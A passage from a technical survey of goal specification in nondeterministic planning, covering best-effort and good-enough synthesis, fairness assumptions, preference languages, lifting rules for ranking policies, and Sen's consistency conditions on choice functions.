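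Conversely, suppose σ passes the test, and a rival σ′ succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats σ. Let h be the history at which the two first act differently in that environment. σ achieves the best value at h but can still fail, so no strategy wins from h. Since σ′ can succeed after h, the best value is pending. σ has this value, so it can also succeed after h, and σ′ can fail because no strategy wins from h. Because the two strategies take different actions at h, an environment strategy can respond to each independently. Some environment strategy therefore lets σ succeed and makes σ′ fail, so σ′ does not dominate σ.

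*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* proves that a best-effort strategy always exists. The proof starts with any strategy, finds a history where it doesn't achieve the best possible value, replaces the strategy from that point on with one that does, and repeats. This may take infinitely many steps, but it converges on a strategy that achieves the best possible value at every history. If some strategy guarantees φ, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

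### The five-state domain

In Baral and Zhao's five-state domain, p is true only in s₄ and the agent starts in s₁. The value of a history that has not yet reached s₄ depends only on its last state.

| State | Best value | Actions that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | pending | a₁ |
| s₂ | winning | a₂ |
| s₃ | pending | a₃, a₄ |
| s₅ | losing | any |

Policy π₅ fails the test in s₁, and π₃ and π₄ fail it in s₂. The policies that pass are π₁, which keeps retrying a₃ in s₃, and π₂, which takes a₄ and may reach the dead end.

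Neither π₁ nor π₂ dominates the other. Suppose a₁ leads to s₃. If a₃ would fail every time and a₄ would succeed, π₂ reaches p and π₁ does not. But if a₃ would succeed at once and a₄ would lead to the dead end, π₁ reaches p and π₂ does not.

Baral and Zhao's goal accepts only π₁. Its strong cyclic part is the only part that rules out π₂. The weak and strong parts together accept the same policies as the best-effort definition. This equivalence holds in any domain with a single target p if the policies are memoryless and the conditions stop applying once the agent has reached p.

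Retrying is better than gambling in s₃ only if the retries eventually work, as fairness assumes. Aminof and colleagues let the user add such an *environment assumption* E, written in LTL. The definition then considers only environment strategies that make E true whatever the agent does. Under fairness, repeating a₃ is certain to succeed, so s₃ becomes winning and π₂ is no longer best-effort. But repeating a₅ in s₂ is also certain to succeed, so π₃ becomes best-effort.

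| Definition of doing one's best | Policies accepted |
|---|---|
| Best effort without fairness | π₁, π₂ |
| Best effort with fairness | π₁, π₃ |
| Baral and Zhao's three conditional goals | π₁ |

Fairness therefore explains why π₂ passes one test and fails the other, but adding it does not make the two definitions agree. Baral and Zhao's goal is stricter than either version of best effort because a policy must satisfy both. Under this goal, the agent may rely on fairness in s₃, where it has no guarantee, but not in s₂, where it has one.

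The same comparison can be made for the robot in the corridor, if it always enters once the door is open.

| Definition | Caretaker on duty | No caretaker | No caretaker and a stiff door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort without fairness | ring | push, kick | kick |
| Best effort with fairness | ring, push | push | kick |

If fairness is assumed, the dominance definition gives sensible results in all three buildings, whereas the strong, strong cyclic and weak standards each worked in only some of them. Like Baral and Zhao's goal, the definition is option-relative, because it accepts the kick in only one building. The designer still has to decide whether it is reasonable to assume fairness.

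### Computing a best-effort strategy

The algorithm in *Best-Effort Synthesis* combines two strategies. One treats the environment as an opponent, and the other treats it as a partner:

1. Build a graph that keeps track of the current situation and the progress made towards φ and E.
2. Find the *winning region*, where the agent can guarantee φ provided that E holds, and a strategy f that does so.
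3. Find the region where the environment can still ensure E, and rule out environment moves that could take the play outside it.
4. Within these limits, find a strategy g that achieves φ if the environment cooperates.
5. Follow f inside the winning region and g everywhere else.

In the five-state domain, without fairness, the winning region consists of s₂ and s₄, and f takes a₂ in s₂. Outside this region, g takes a₁ in s₁ and may take either a₃ or a₄ in s₃, since both can lead to s₄ in one step. The algorithm may return π₁ or π₂, depending on how it breaks this tie.

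Finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas. Ordinary synthesis, which looks only for a strategy that guarantees φ, is in the same class, which is why the paper is subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". Earlier methods gave only a quadruply exponential upper bound. In planning, where the domain is a separate input, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* gives a worst-case time that is doubly exponential in the goal and singly exponential in the domain.

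Algorithms with the same worst-case complexity can have very different running times. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three implementations that represent large sets of states compactly. All three use the same components, but how they combine them significantly affects their speed. The fastest uses the same graph for every game, even though this rules out some chances to make the graphs smaller.

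### Why assumptions must stay outside the goal

In ordinary synthesis, a designer can drop an assumption E by replacing the goal φ with "if E, then φ". This does not work for best effort. Aminof and colleagues show why with the example of a droid, C-3PO, that has to load boxes onto a ship. It can load at most 30 kilograms per step. Its captors will dismantle it if the ship has to leave before the loading is finished, or if it ever stops while boxes are waiting. If it sees Luke Skywalker, it will be rescued two steps later. The droid's goal is to avoid being dismantled until it is rescued.

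If E contains these rules, a best-effort strategy keeps loading whenever there are boxes to load, unless the droid has seen Luke or the ship has to leave. Suppose instead that the goal is "if the rules hold, then I am not dismantled before I am rescued", and consider an environment strategy that starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If the droid loads nothing, its captors break their own rule and leave it alone, which satisfies the new goal. If it loads some boxes, the ship has to leave at once and the captors dismantle the droid, as the rules require. Idling therefore succeeds against an environment strategy under which loading fails, so no strategy that starts by loading dominates idling. A strategy can thus be best-effort for the new goal even if it always gets the droid dismantled when the captors follow the rules.

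The assumption may also prove false while the agent is acting. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) deals with GR(1), a restricted class of specifications that takes exponentially less computation to handle than full LTL. The paper's strategies are optimistic at first and adjust when the environment violates an assumption.

The environment may also include other agents. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) defines best effort for a single agent, relative to the strategies its peers might follow, and for a group's combination of strategies.

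Best effort also treats φ as all or nothing. If φ requires a robot to visit four rooms and one becomes inaccessible, every strategy is best-effort from then on, including one that visits none of the others. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) instead gives the agent several objectives, which the user can weight by importance. In one example, the environment's choice determines whether the robot can guarantee visiting Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. A method called *max-observation synthesis* lets the robot observe that choice and act accordingly.

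### When the probabilities are unknown

An assumption about chance can also replace fairness. In *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (2022), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues consider an agent that knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. A history is now winning if the agent achieves its goal with probability one, losing if the probability is zero, and pending otherwise. A policy is *stochastic best-effort* if it gives every history the best available value.

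Suppose someone offers an agent money that it can only use to place one of two bets, and the agent doesn't know the odds of either. If it wants to win, it should accept the money and place a bet, but it has no basis for choosing between the two. Accepting the money and placing either bet is a stochastic best-effort strategy, while refusing the money is not.

A policy that maximises the probability of success is always stochastic best-effort, but a stochastic best-effort policy need not maximise that probability. If one action succeeds with probability 7/10 and the other with probability 1/10, both are pending, so both qualify. An agent that knows the probabilities ignores useful information if it relies on this definition alone.

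However, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can bet once, and its chance of winning is 1/3 if it bets immediately, 2/5 if it waits one step, 3/7 if it waits two, and so on, approaching but never reaching 1/2. Whenever it bets, it would have had a better chance by waiting one more step. Still, every policy except waiting forever is stochastic best-effort.

Ignoring the exact probabilities also makes the policy more robust. If a policy with finite memory is stochastic best-effort for one assignment of probabilities, it is also stochastic best-effort for every other assignment with the same possible outcomes. This result covers LTL goals and requires that the possible outcomes depend only on the current state and action, and that their probabilities stay above some fixed positive number. The second condition excludes cases like a door that opens with probability 1/3 on the first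 push, 1/9 on the second, 1/27 on the third, and so on. Each push might work, but the chance that the door ever opens is less than 1/2.

A planner can therefore choose convenient probabilities, such as making all outcomes of an action equally likely, and compute an optimal policy. In the five-state domain, a₁ then leads to s₂, s₃ and s₅ with probability 1/3 each. Policies π₁ and π₃ reach p with probability 2/3, while π₂ and π₄ reach it with probability 1/2, because a₄ succeeds only half the time. The planner returns π₁ or π₃, the two best-effort policies under fairness.

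This definition judges each history separately. In *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues return to comparing strategies by dominance. One strategy dominates another if its probability of success is at least as high for every assignment of probabilities, and higher for at least one. They prove that undominated strategies exist for every *Borel* goal, a very broad class that includes all LTL goals. For LTL goals in domains that meet the two conditions above, finding an undominated strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder than finding an optimal strategy when the probabilities are known.

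The two definitions can give different results for goals that LTL cannot express. In one example, the agent chooses between two random walks and succeeds if the chosen walk ever reaches a given point. For some probabilities only the first walk is certain to succeed, and for others only the second is. No strategy has the best value in both cases, so none meets the 2022 definition, but some meet the dominance definition.

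### Best effort as a tie-breaker

Sometimes a planner knows a range for each probability. A *robust Markov decision process* represents this with a set of possible transition probabilities, and assigns rewards to actions instead of stating a goal. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward under the worst probabilities in the set, with later rewards counting for less. Several policies may be equally good in the worst case but differ in how well they do in other cases.

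In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) use dominance to choose among policies that are optimal in the worst case. Such a policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under all the possible probabilities and better under some. In a small example, the agent wants to reach a state that gives a reward. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action works, so every policy is optimal by that standard. Only the policy that always takes the second action is best-effort, because that action is more likely to work whenever ξ is above 0.

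The algorithm first finds the policies that are optimal in the worst case. If there are several, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If some are still tied, it compares how quickly their expected rewards change as the probabilities move away from the two extremes.

Abate and colleagues tested the first two steps on grids where an agent must reach a goal square in as few moves as possible. The agent has two ways to move in each direction. One slips with a fixed probability, and the other slips with a probability between a lower value and that fixed one. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort. The researchers compared PRISM, a standard tool for analysing such models, with a version that made an extra pass to break ties, and varied how often the best-effort action came first in the list of available actions.

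| Grid states | Best-effort choices by PRISM if listed first never / half the time / always | Time for PRISM | Time with extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.9% / 59.6% / 89.9% | 1.9–2.0 s | 3.8–3.9 s |
| 900 | 23.3% / 62.0% / 87.4% | 2.1 s | 4.0–4.2 s |
| 10,000 | 21.2% / 39.3% / 85.4% | 48.9–54.9 s | 54.4–61.2 s |

PRISM's choices depended heavily on the order of the list. With the extra pass, the policy chose the best-effort action in every state. The pass added only about 11 per cent to the running time on the largest grid.

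A second test used the paper's own implementation and a more general kind of uncertainty. On 900 states, finding a worst-case optimal policy took about 163 seconds. The extra pass raised this to about 274 seconds, while comparing rates of change instead raised it to only about 172. Both methods again found the best-effort action everywhere. The grids were designed to contain ties, so these tests show that the tie-breaking is correct and runs in a reasonable time, but not how often it would matter in practice. The method also never accepts a slightly worse worst-case result, however much better the policy would do in other cases.

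### Good-enough synthesis

Almagor and Kupferman's *good-enough synthesis* takes a different approach to goals that no strategy can guarantee. The environment produces a sequence of inputs, and the system responds with outputs. The system must succeed on every input sequence for which some output sequence would satisfy the specification, and may fail on the rest.

A good-enough strategy must succeed on every input sequence on which some strategy could succeed, so it does at least as well as every alternative. This is more demanding than best effort, which only requires that no other strategy dominate the chosen one, so good-enough strategies do not always exist.

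Suppose the input sequence fixes in advance how each action would turn out at each step, and the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Then the five-state domain has no dominant strategy. If the agent in s₃ retries a₃ forever, it fails on a sequence where a₃ never works but a₄ would have succeeded. If it switches to a₄ after some number of failures, it fails on a sequence where the next retry would have worked but a₄ leads to the dead end. In both cases, the agent had no way of knowing which action would succeed.

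For LTL, finding a good-enough strategy for φ reduces to ordinary synthesis for the goal "if some outputs would satisfy φ on this input, then satisfy φ". *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (Li et al., 2021) proves that this reduction fails for finite trajectories and gives a specialised algorithm for that case. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than translating the problem into LTL over infinite trajectories.

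As with best effort, the worst-case running time for an LTL specification is doubly exponential, mainly because the specification must be translated into a deterministic automaton. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) considers specifications that are already deterministic parity automata, which label their states with numbers called priorities and accept an infinite input according to which priorities recur forever. For these specifications, deciding whether a good-enough strategy exists takes polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed, and polynomial space in general.

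## The view that a goal is a fixed ranking and only the choice varies

The post office customer who wants the fastest service may rank services by speed whichever ones are available. If all goals are like this, an agent's goal is a fixed ranking, and what is available determines only which option ranks highest.

Write Y ≻ X if the agent ranks outcome set Y above outcome set X. At s in Φ, the agent may choose any X in Menu(s,Φ) for which

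no Y in Menu(s,Φ) has Y ≻ X.

The initial state and the domain determine the menu, while the relation ≻ is the same everywhere.

A fixed ranking can produce the same judgments that Baral and Zhao used to show that goals depend on the available options. Suppose the agent ranks policies that guarantee p first, other policies that keep p reachable second, and everything else last. The agent then takes a₁ in the first of their two domains and repeats a₂ in the second, where a₁ is missing. The collection of acceptable outcome sets still depends on the available options. A defender of the ranking can accept this and reply that the collection is the agent's choice, while the goal is the ranking that produced it.

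With fixed sets of trajectories, a designer has to pick the strong standard for one building and the weak standard for another. The ranking also avoids this, because it contains both standards as levels. The user can state the ranking without knowing whether the building has a caretaker.

### Goals as preferences, other things equal

In *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991), Wellman and Doyle defined goals in terms of a ranking of outcomes. They objected that a yes-or-no goal gives an agent no basis for choosing between two plans that both achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does. They treated the ranking as fundamental and goals as a convenient approximation to it.

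Wellman and Doyle reject the crudest way to connect a goal to a ranking, which is to rank every outcome that satisfies the goal above every outcome that does not. Their example is a hungry monkey that wants bananas. Some outcomes in which it has bananas are worse than some in which it has none, because it may have waited a very long time or slipped on a peel on the way.

Their definition compares outcomes that differ only in the goal. Describe each outcome by whether p holds and by a second component b, which records everything else. Then p is a goal if

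(p, b) is at least as good as (¬p, b)

for every b that is possible both with p and without it. It is a *strict* goal if, in addition, (p, b) is better for at least one b.

Suppose a user scores the robot's possible results as follows.

| | Door intact | Door broken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot inside | 10 | 4 |
| Robot in the corridor | 6 | 0 |

Being inside is a strict goal, since 10 is more than 6 and 4 is more than 0. Keeping the door intact is also a strict goal, since 10 is more than 4 and 6 is more than 0. Yet the user would rather leave the robot in the corridor than have it break the door to get in. The two goals do not determine this preference, because if the user swapped the 4 and the 6, both would still be goals but breaking the door would be worth it. Wellman and Doyle accept that goals alone often do not determine which action to take, and that the user must then say how much each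 goal matters.

Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that the phrase "other things equal" is essential. Without the phrase, every outcome with the robot inside would be at least as good as every outcome with it in the corridor, and every outcome with an intact door would be at least as good as every outcome with a broken one. By the first condition, "inside, broken" is at least as good as "corridor, intact". By the second, "corridor, intact" is at least as good as "inside, broken", so the two must tie. The same reasoning applies to any number of logically independent goals, so the user could distinguish complete success, partial success and complete failure, but would have to treat all partial successes as equal.

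"Relative" in that title means that an agent desires p compared with its alternative, with everything else held constant. Wellman and Doyle also write of the "relativity of goals", meaning that a goal can depend on how one describes the outcomes. For example, someone might prefer to wear a raincoat in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the description lists "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" separately, wearing a raincoat is not a goal, because it is better in the rain and worse when it is dry. The result changes if "out in the rain" is replaced with two other items, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing one and not in the rain". When it is dry, putting on the coat now changes both of these items as well. Everything else can be held constant only in the rain, where wearing a raincoat is better, so it becomes a goal.

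Neither kind of relativity makes the ranking depend on which options are available. If the last raincoat shop closes, the person may have to get wet, but they still rank the outcomes the same way.

### Languages that rank trajectories

Planning researchers have designed several languages in which a user can rank whole trajectories. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) introduced one called PP. It separates the goal, which a plan must achieve, from preferences, which a plan may or may not satisfy. In one example, a user has to get to the airport and prefers taking a taxi to driving. If taking a taxi were a requirement, no plan would work on a day without taxis, but because it is only a preference, the user can still drive.

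The simplest preferences in PP are *basic desires*, which are temporal formulas about the states and actions on a trajectory. One trajectory is better than another with respect to a desire if only the first satisfies it. A user can also put desires in order, as in φ₁ ◁ φ₂ ◁ φ₃. The better of two trajectories is then the one that satisfies the first desire on which they differ. For example, a student may want to arrive at school with a coffee. The best trajectory includes a detour to the coffee shop, but if the student has no money, the best one available goes straight to school.

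PP does not fully separate the ranking from the options, because its *enabled desires* compare two actions only when both are executable. For example, "taxi before driving" means that if both actions are executable, the agent takes the taxi and does not drive. The domain description sets the conditions under which an action is executable, and if those conditions change, the same expression places a different constraint on trajectories. The user can avoid this by writing the conditions out in full, but then has to anticipate them.

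Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011), in *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, modified PP so that users can say how much they prefer one alternative to another. Their main example is Claire, who is tired, hungry and particular about her dinner. Her preference about what to eat is

◇eat(spaghetti) [0] ≫ ◇eat(pizza) [0.4] ≫ ◇eat(crêpes) [0.5].

The numbers give the distance from her ideal. She strongly prefers spaghetti, and likes pizza only slightly more than crêpes. She has a second preference about how she gets the meal, with distances of 0 for a takeaway, 0.2 for cooking without leaving home, 0.7 for a restaurant and 0.9 for cooking after a trip outside.

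Suppose Claire's only options are to buy ingredients and cook spaghetti, or to order a pizza. The language lets her combine the preferences by adding the numbers, which gives 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 for the spaghetti and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for the pizza. She orders the pizza because it has the lower total. If the pizzeria is closed, she cooks, though neither preference has changed. She could also give the first preference absolute priority, in which case she would cook the spaghetti even if the pizzeria were open.

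The two languages sometimes rank the same trajectories differently. In Bienvenu and colleagues' language, only the best alternative Claire achieves counts, so eating both pizza and crêpes is no better than eating pizza alone. If she wrote the same list in PP, eating both would be better, because the two dinners tie on spaghetti and pizza, and only one includes crêpes.

Gerevini and Long created PDDL3 by adding preferences to PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. The 2006 International Planning Competition included a track for PDDL3. Zhao compares PDDL3 with PP using the example of a man who has to attend a seminar and would like breakfast first. In PDDL3, attending the seminar is a hard goal and breakfast is a soft one, so a plan that skips breakfast still achieves the goal, even if he had time to eat. In PP, as Zhao reads it, that plan is acceptable only if no plan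 includes both breakfast and the seminar.

Some planners combine soft goals numerically. *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences* (Son, Pontelli and Baral) gives the usual formula, in which a plan's value is the total reward for the preferences it satisfies minus the total penalty for those it doesn't.

All these languages compare single trajectories. A PP trajectory may include non-deterministic actions, but the comparison covers only one outcome of each. Son and colleagues therefore describe PP as comparing only weak plans. In a non-deterministic domain, the agent may need luck to follow the best trajectory.

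### From trajectories to outcome sets

A ranking of individual trajectories is not enough to rank policies, as Freire and Delgado (2017) point out in *GUBS*. The user also needs a *lifting rule*, which turns a ranking of trajectories into a ranking of outcome sets. Suppose a courier robot can take any of four routes, and its user scores each possible run from 0 to 10.

| Route | Possible scores | Worst | Best | Average |
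|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 (90%), 6 (10%) | 4 | 6 | 4.2 |
| C | 0 (90%), 10 (10%) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 3 (50%), 9 (50%) | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Four common rules give four different answers:

- The *worst-case* rule compares the lowest scores, so A and B tie for first place.
- The *best-case* rule compares the highest scores and selects C.
- The *worst-then-best* rule uses the highest scores to break ties between the lowest, so it selects B.
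- The *expected-utility* rule compares the averages and selects D.

A more cautious rule ranks one set at least as high as another only if everything in the first is at least as good as everything in the second. Doyle and colleagues consider this rule for sets of outcomes and find it too weak to be useful. Here it ranks B above A but does not rank C against any other route. It also does not rank C at least as high as itself, because C can score either 0 or 10, and 0 is not as good as 10.

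Expected utility needs more information than the other rules, including the probabilities that Φ leaves out. Wellman and Doyle note that a plan with uncertain results leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent's preferences have to cover such distributions. Expected utility also depends on the exact scores, not just their order. If the user raised the top score from 10 to 100, the runs would stay in the same order and the other three rules would give the same answers, but the average for C would rise from 1 to 10 and expected utility would select C instead of D.

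So a fixed ranking of trajectories doesn't determine what the agent should do, even when the menu is known. Someone who holds that the goal is a ranking must either include the lifting rule in the goal or rank outcome sets directly.

### When trajectories only succeed or fail

The goal "try your best to reach the room" seems to need only two scores for trajectories, 1 for getting in and 0 for not getting in. An outcome set can then contain only successes, only failures, or some of each. A rule that depends only on which scores occur can distinguish only these three cases.

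When the only scores are 0 and 1, the worst-case, best-case and worst-then-best rules cannot distinguish a strong cyclic policy from a gamble with a dead end. Pushing until the door opens (the strong cyclic policy) and kicking it (the gamble) can each succeed or fail. Each therefore has a worst score of 0 and a best score of 1, so all three rules rank them equally.

If we assume fairness, pushing is certain to succeed, and this separates them. Expected utility also separates them if each push has the same chance of working, because with scores of 0 and 1 it equals the probability of success. But in both cases pushing now ties with ringing for the caretaker, so the ranking no longer puts a guarantee above a policy that relies on repeated attempts.

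The user could instead add a third grade, so that a jammed door scores 0, a door that stays closed scores 1, and getting in scores 2.

| Policy | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, then enter | 2 | 2 |
| Push until the door opens, then enter | 1 | 2 |
| Kick, and enter if the door opens | 0 | 2 |
| Stand still | 1 | 1 |

Pushing now ranks above kicking under the worst-case rule, but so does standing still. The worst-then-best rule does not help, because the worst scores for kicking and standing still differ. A robot that follows either rule therefore stands still when the caretaker has gone home and the door is too stiff to push. Comparing the best scores first and using the worst scores to break ties fixes this. The ranking is then ring, push, kick, stand still, which gives a sensible choice in all three buildings.

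Even this version fails if the robot has a memory, because the robot can then follow a policy of pushing once and giving up if the door stays closed. The best trajectory of this policy is an immediate success and the worst is a door that stays closed forever, the same as for the policy of pushing until the door opens. No rule based only on the best and worst scores can distinguish the two policies. Only the persistent policy includes trajectories on which a later push works, so the ranking has to take account of the whole outcome set.

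### Trading success against cost

When the probabilities are known, policies are commonly ranked by the *dual criterion*, which compares the probability of success first and uses the expected cost of successful runs only to break ties. Freire and Delgado argue that this gives success too much weight. If one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1,000 and another with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1, the dual criterion selects the first. They prove that it can select a policy with an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability.

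One proposal is to score each run by u(C), where C is its total cost and u decreases as the cost rises, and to add a constant K if the run reaches the goal. The agent maximises the expected score. If u stays between 0 and 1 and K is greater than 1, every successful run scores more than every failed one, and lower-cost successes score more than higher-cost ones. K determines how much risk the agent accepts. In the example, any K above 89 guarantees that the agent selects the policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.9, whatever the costs.

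Freire and Delgado's test problem is a river on a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a bridge at one end and a waterfall at the other. An agent near the waterfall has to reach the opposite bank. Crossing by the bridge always works and takes 201 moves, so the dual criterion always selects it. In the weakest current they use, each attempt to swim one square across has a 40 per cent chance of carrying the agent one square downstream instead. If the agent walks eight squares upstream before swimming, it gets across about 99.4 per cent of the time. A successful crossing takes exactly 21 moves, because each move spent drifting downstream saves a step on the other bank.

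With their choice of u(C) = e^(−0.1C), this swim scores higher than the bridge if K is below about 20.5, and lower if K is above that. So K = 2 and K = 30, for example, give the same ranking of individual runs but opposite rankings of these two policies.

A different method gives the agent a fixed penalty for giving up. Freire and Delgado show that for any penalty, there is a domain in which the agent prefers a policy with a lower chance of success. A designer might have to raise the penalty when the agent moves to a domain with higher costs, so that every successful run is still better than every failure. K doesn't have to change, so it is better suited to a goal that is supposed to stay the same across domains. With K, however, the best policy may depend on the costs the agent has already incurred, so the agent has to keep track of them.

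### Rankings of policies

A user who does not know the probabilities can rank policies by the conditions they meet. The ranking at the start of this section, which puts guarantees first, is an example. It is too coarse for Baral and Zhao's five-state domain, where π₁ to π₄ tie unless the agent applies the ranking again in every state it reaches.

A conditional plan can achieve a highly ranked goal on one run and a lower-ranked one on another. In *Contingent Planning with Goal Preferences* (2006), Dmitry Shaparau, Marco Pistore and Paolo Traverso therefore defined what makes such a plan optimal as a whole and gave an algorithm for finding optimal plans.

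Son and colleagues use *default logic*, a logic for rules that hold unless something blocks them. The user lists preferences in order of priority. In a deterministic domain with a known initial state, the simplest version goes down the list and adopts each preference that some available plan can satisfy together with those already adopted. A traveller from New York to San Francisco might want the fastest trip and the cheapest. If no plan offers both, the traveller gets whichever has priority. The list stays fixed, and the available plans determine how much of it the agent can satisfy.

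The method works less well when actions have several possible results, because a policy satisfies a preference only if every run does. Suppose the robot at the stiff door has the single preference ◇inside. One run of kicking gets the robot inside, so kicking does not satisfy the opposite condition, "never inside". The preference therefore counts as possible, and the rule requires the robot to adopt it. But no policy satisfies it on every run, so the problem has no solution and the robot gets no advice to kick. Son and colleagues suggest adding formulas from π-CTL\* to their language, which would let the user list E_pol◇inside as a second preference. The first preference would still need a form that counts as impossible when no policy can guarantee it.

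Zhao's operator ⊵ ranks policies by such formulas. Zhao defines f ⊵ g by a condition equivalent to this formula of P-CTL\*:

(f ∧ g) ∨ (f ∧ ¬EP(f ∧ g)) ∨ (g ∧ ¬EP f) ∨ (¬EP f ∧ ¬EP g).

The four parts correspond to the operator's four levels, from both f and g down to neither. In each part after the first, EP is used only to check that no available policy reaches a higher level. This fits the ranking view, in which the order of results is fixed and the agent chooses the best one available. If g is always true, f ⊵ g reduces to EP f → f, or "do f if you can". "Guarantee p if you can" is therefore the same instruction as "prefer guaranteeing p to everything else".

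The operator ⊵ does not distinguish a goal that is nearly met from one that is missed entirely. Zhao gives the example of a man who exercises every day before dinner, until a friend asks to meet him at that time tomorrow. He will miss one day and then carry on. His goal, written as a condition on every day, is false whether he misses one day or all of them, so ⊵ can rank the first above the second only if he writes a separate formula for the exception.

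Nested preferences can also fail to match any fixed ranking. Suppose a robot's goal is "deliver ⊵ (recharge ⊵ report)". It can do nothing, which achieves none of these, or follow one of three other policies.

| Policy | Deliver | Recharge | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |

Only C satisfies the inner preference, because it both recharges and reports, but C does not deliver. The robot therefore only has to deliver, so both A and B are acceptable. Removing the charger makes C unavailable. B is then the best policy for the inner preference, and because B also delivers, A is no longer acceptable.

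Removing C makes A unacceptable, even though the robot would never have used C. No fixed ranking can produce this result. If A was acceptable when all three policies were available, B did not rank above A, and removing C cannot change that. Zhao's language can therefore express goals that a single ranking of outcome sets cannot. In this example, the user probably did not intend A's acceptability to depend on C, and could avoid this by writing "(deliver ⊵ recharge) ⊵ report", which accepts only B whether or not C is available.

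## Does the goal or only the choice depend on the options?

In the delivery example, removing policy C made policy A unacceptable, which alone ruled out every fixed ranking. Economists have a general theory of when a pattern of choices can come from a fixed ranking, and it can be applied to one goal at a time.

In that theory, a *choice function* c takes a menu M and returns c(M), the options that are acceptable from it. Zhao's mappings have the same form if the options are outcome sets. A fixed relation ≻ *explains* c if, for every menu M, c(M) contains exactly those options in M that no other option in M beats. If such a relation exists and has no cycles, a defender of the ranking view can say that the relation is the goal and that only the choice depends on the menu. Otherwise, the ranking view fails for that goal, at least while the options are described in the same way.

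### Contraction and expansion consistency

Two conditions matter most. In *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence*, Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017) credit the first to Chernoff and the second to the economist Amartya Sen.

- *Contraction consistency*: if X is acceptable from a menu, it is also acceptable from every smaller menu that contains it.
- *Expansion consistency*: if X is acceptable from each of two menus, it is also acceptable from the menu that combines them.

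An example in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) violates the first condition. A diner picks apple pie when the alternative is brownies, but picks brownies after learning that crème caramel is available too. Brownies are therefore acceptable on the three-dessert menu but not on the two-dessert one.

Contraction consistency requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options are removed, but it allows an unacceptable option to become acceptable. In Baral and Zhao's two domains, a₂ becomes acceptable when a₁ is removed, which makes the goal option-relative but does not violate the condition.

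Sen proved in 1971 that a fixed relation explains a choice function exactly when both conditions hold. As *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes, his theorem assumes that every finite, non-empty set of options can occur as a menu. It also assumes that at least one option on every menu is acceptable.

If an option is acceptable exactly when nothing on the menu beats it, both consistency conditions hold, because an option unbeaten on one menu is unbeaten on any smaller menu containing it, and an option unbeaten on each of two menus is unbeaten on the combined menu. For the converse, suppose both conditions hold, and let "Y beats X" mean that X is unacceptable from the menu {X, Y}. If X is acceptable from M, contraction consistency makes it acceptable from every pair {X, Y} with Y in M, so nothing in M beats it. If instead we start from the assumption that nothing in M beats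 X, then X is acceptable from each of those pairs, and expansion consistency makes it acceptable from M.

The relation need not put the options on a single scale. A single scale requires a third condition: if two options are both acceptable from one menu, then adding options to that menu must leave both acceptable or neither.

The second half of the proof uses menus with only two options, which an agent may never face, because standing still is always available and an agent with memory can often combine two available policies into a third. When some menus are missing, the two conditions are still necessary but may not be sufficient. Cantone and colleagues give an example with four options that satisfies contraction consistency although no relation explains it. In another of their examples, the only menus are single options and pairs, and the choices form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over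 C, and C over A. A relation explains those choices, but it could not be extended to the menu of all three, because each option would lose to another.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* recovers Sen's result for menus that contain every random mixture of their members, given suitable continuity assumptions. For arbitrary menus, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) builds on Marcel Richter's condition that X must be acceptable from M if, for each other option Y in M, X is acceptable from some menu that includes Y. This condition is enough for a relation to exist, though the relation may still contain cycles.

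If a goal violates contraction consistency even once on an agent's menus, no fixed ranking explains it. The safest way to prove that a ranking does explain a goal is to construct that ranking. The results below for particular goals are original derivations from the definitions and do not come from Baral and Zhao or Sen.

### A goal judged once, at the start

When the goal "guarantee p if possible, otherwise keep p reachable" is applied only in the initial state, the ranking at the start of the previous section already gives the right results in Baral and Zhao's two domains and for almost every other set of options. It places policies that guarantee p first (grade 2), other policies that keep p reachable second (grade 1) and all remaining policies last (grade 0).

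An outcome set's grade depends only on which trajectories it contains, so it is the same in every domain. The goal accepts the outcome sets with the highest grade on the menu. If the menu includes outcome sets of grade 2, the goal accepts only those. If the best grade on the menu is 1, it accepts the outcome sets of grade 1.

The only complication arises when every option on the menu has a grade of 0. Then no option meets the goal, whereas a ranking would accept them all because they tie. Adding a fixed pass mark of 1 to the ranking removes this difference. The pass mark is an absolute goal, so it adds no new dependence on the options.

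When the order of grades and the pass mark are both fixed, only the choice depends on the available options, even though no fixed collection of outcome sets can express the goal.

### A goal judged in every state

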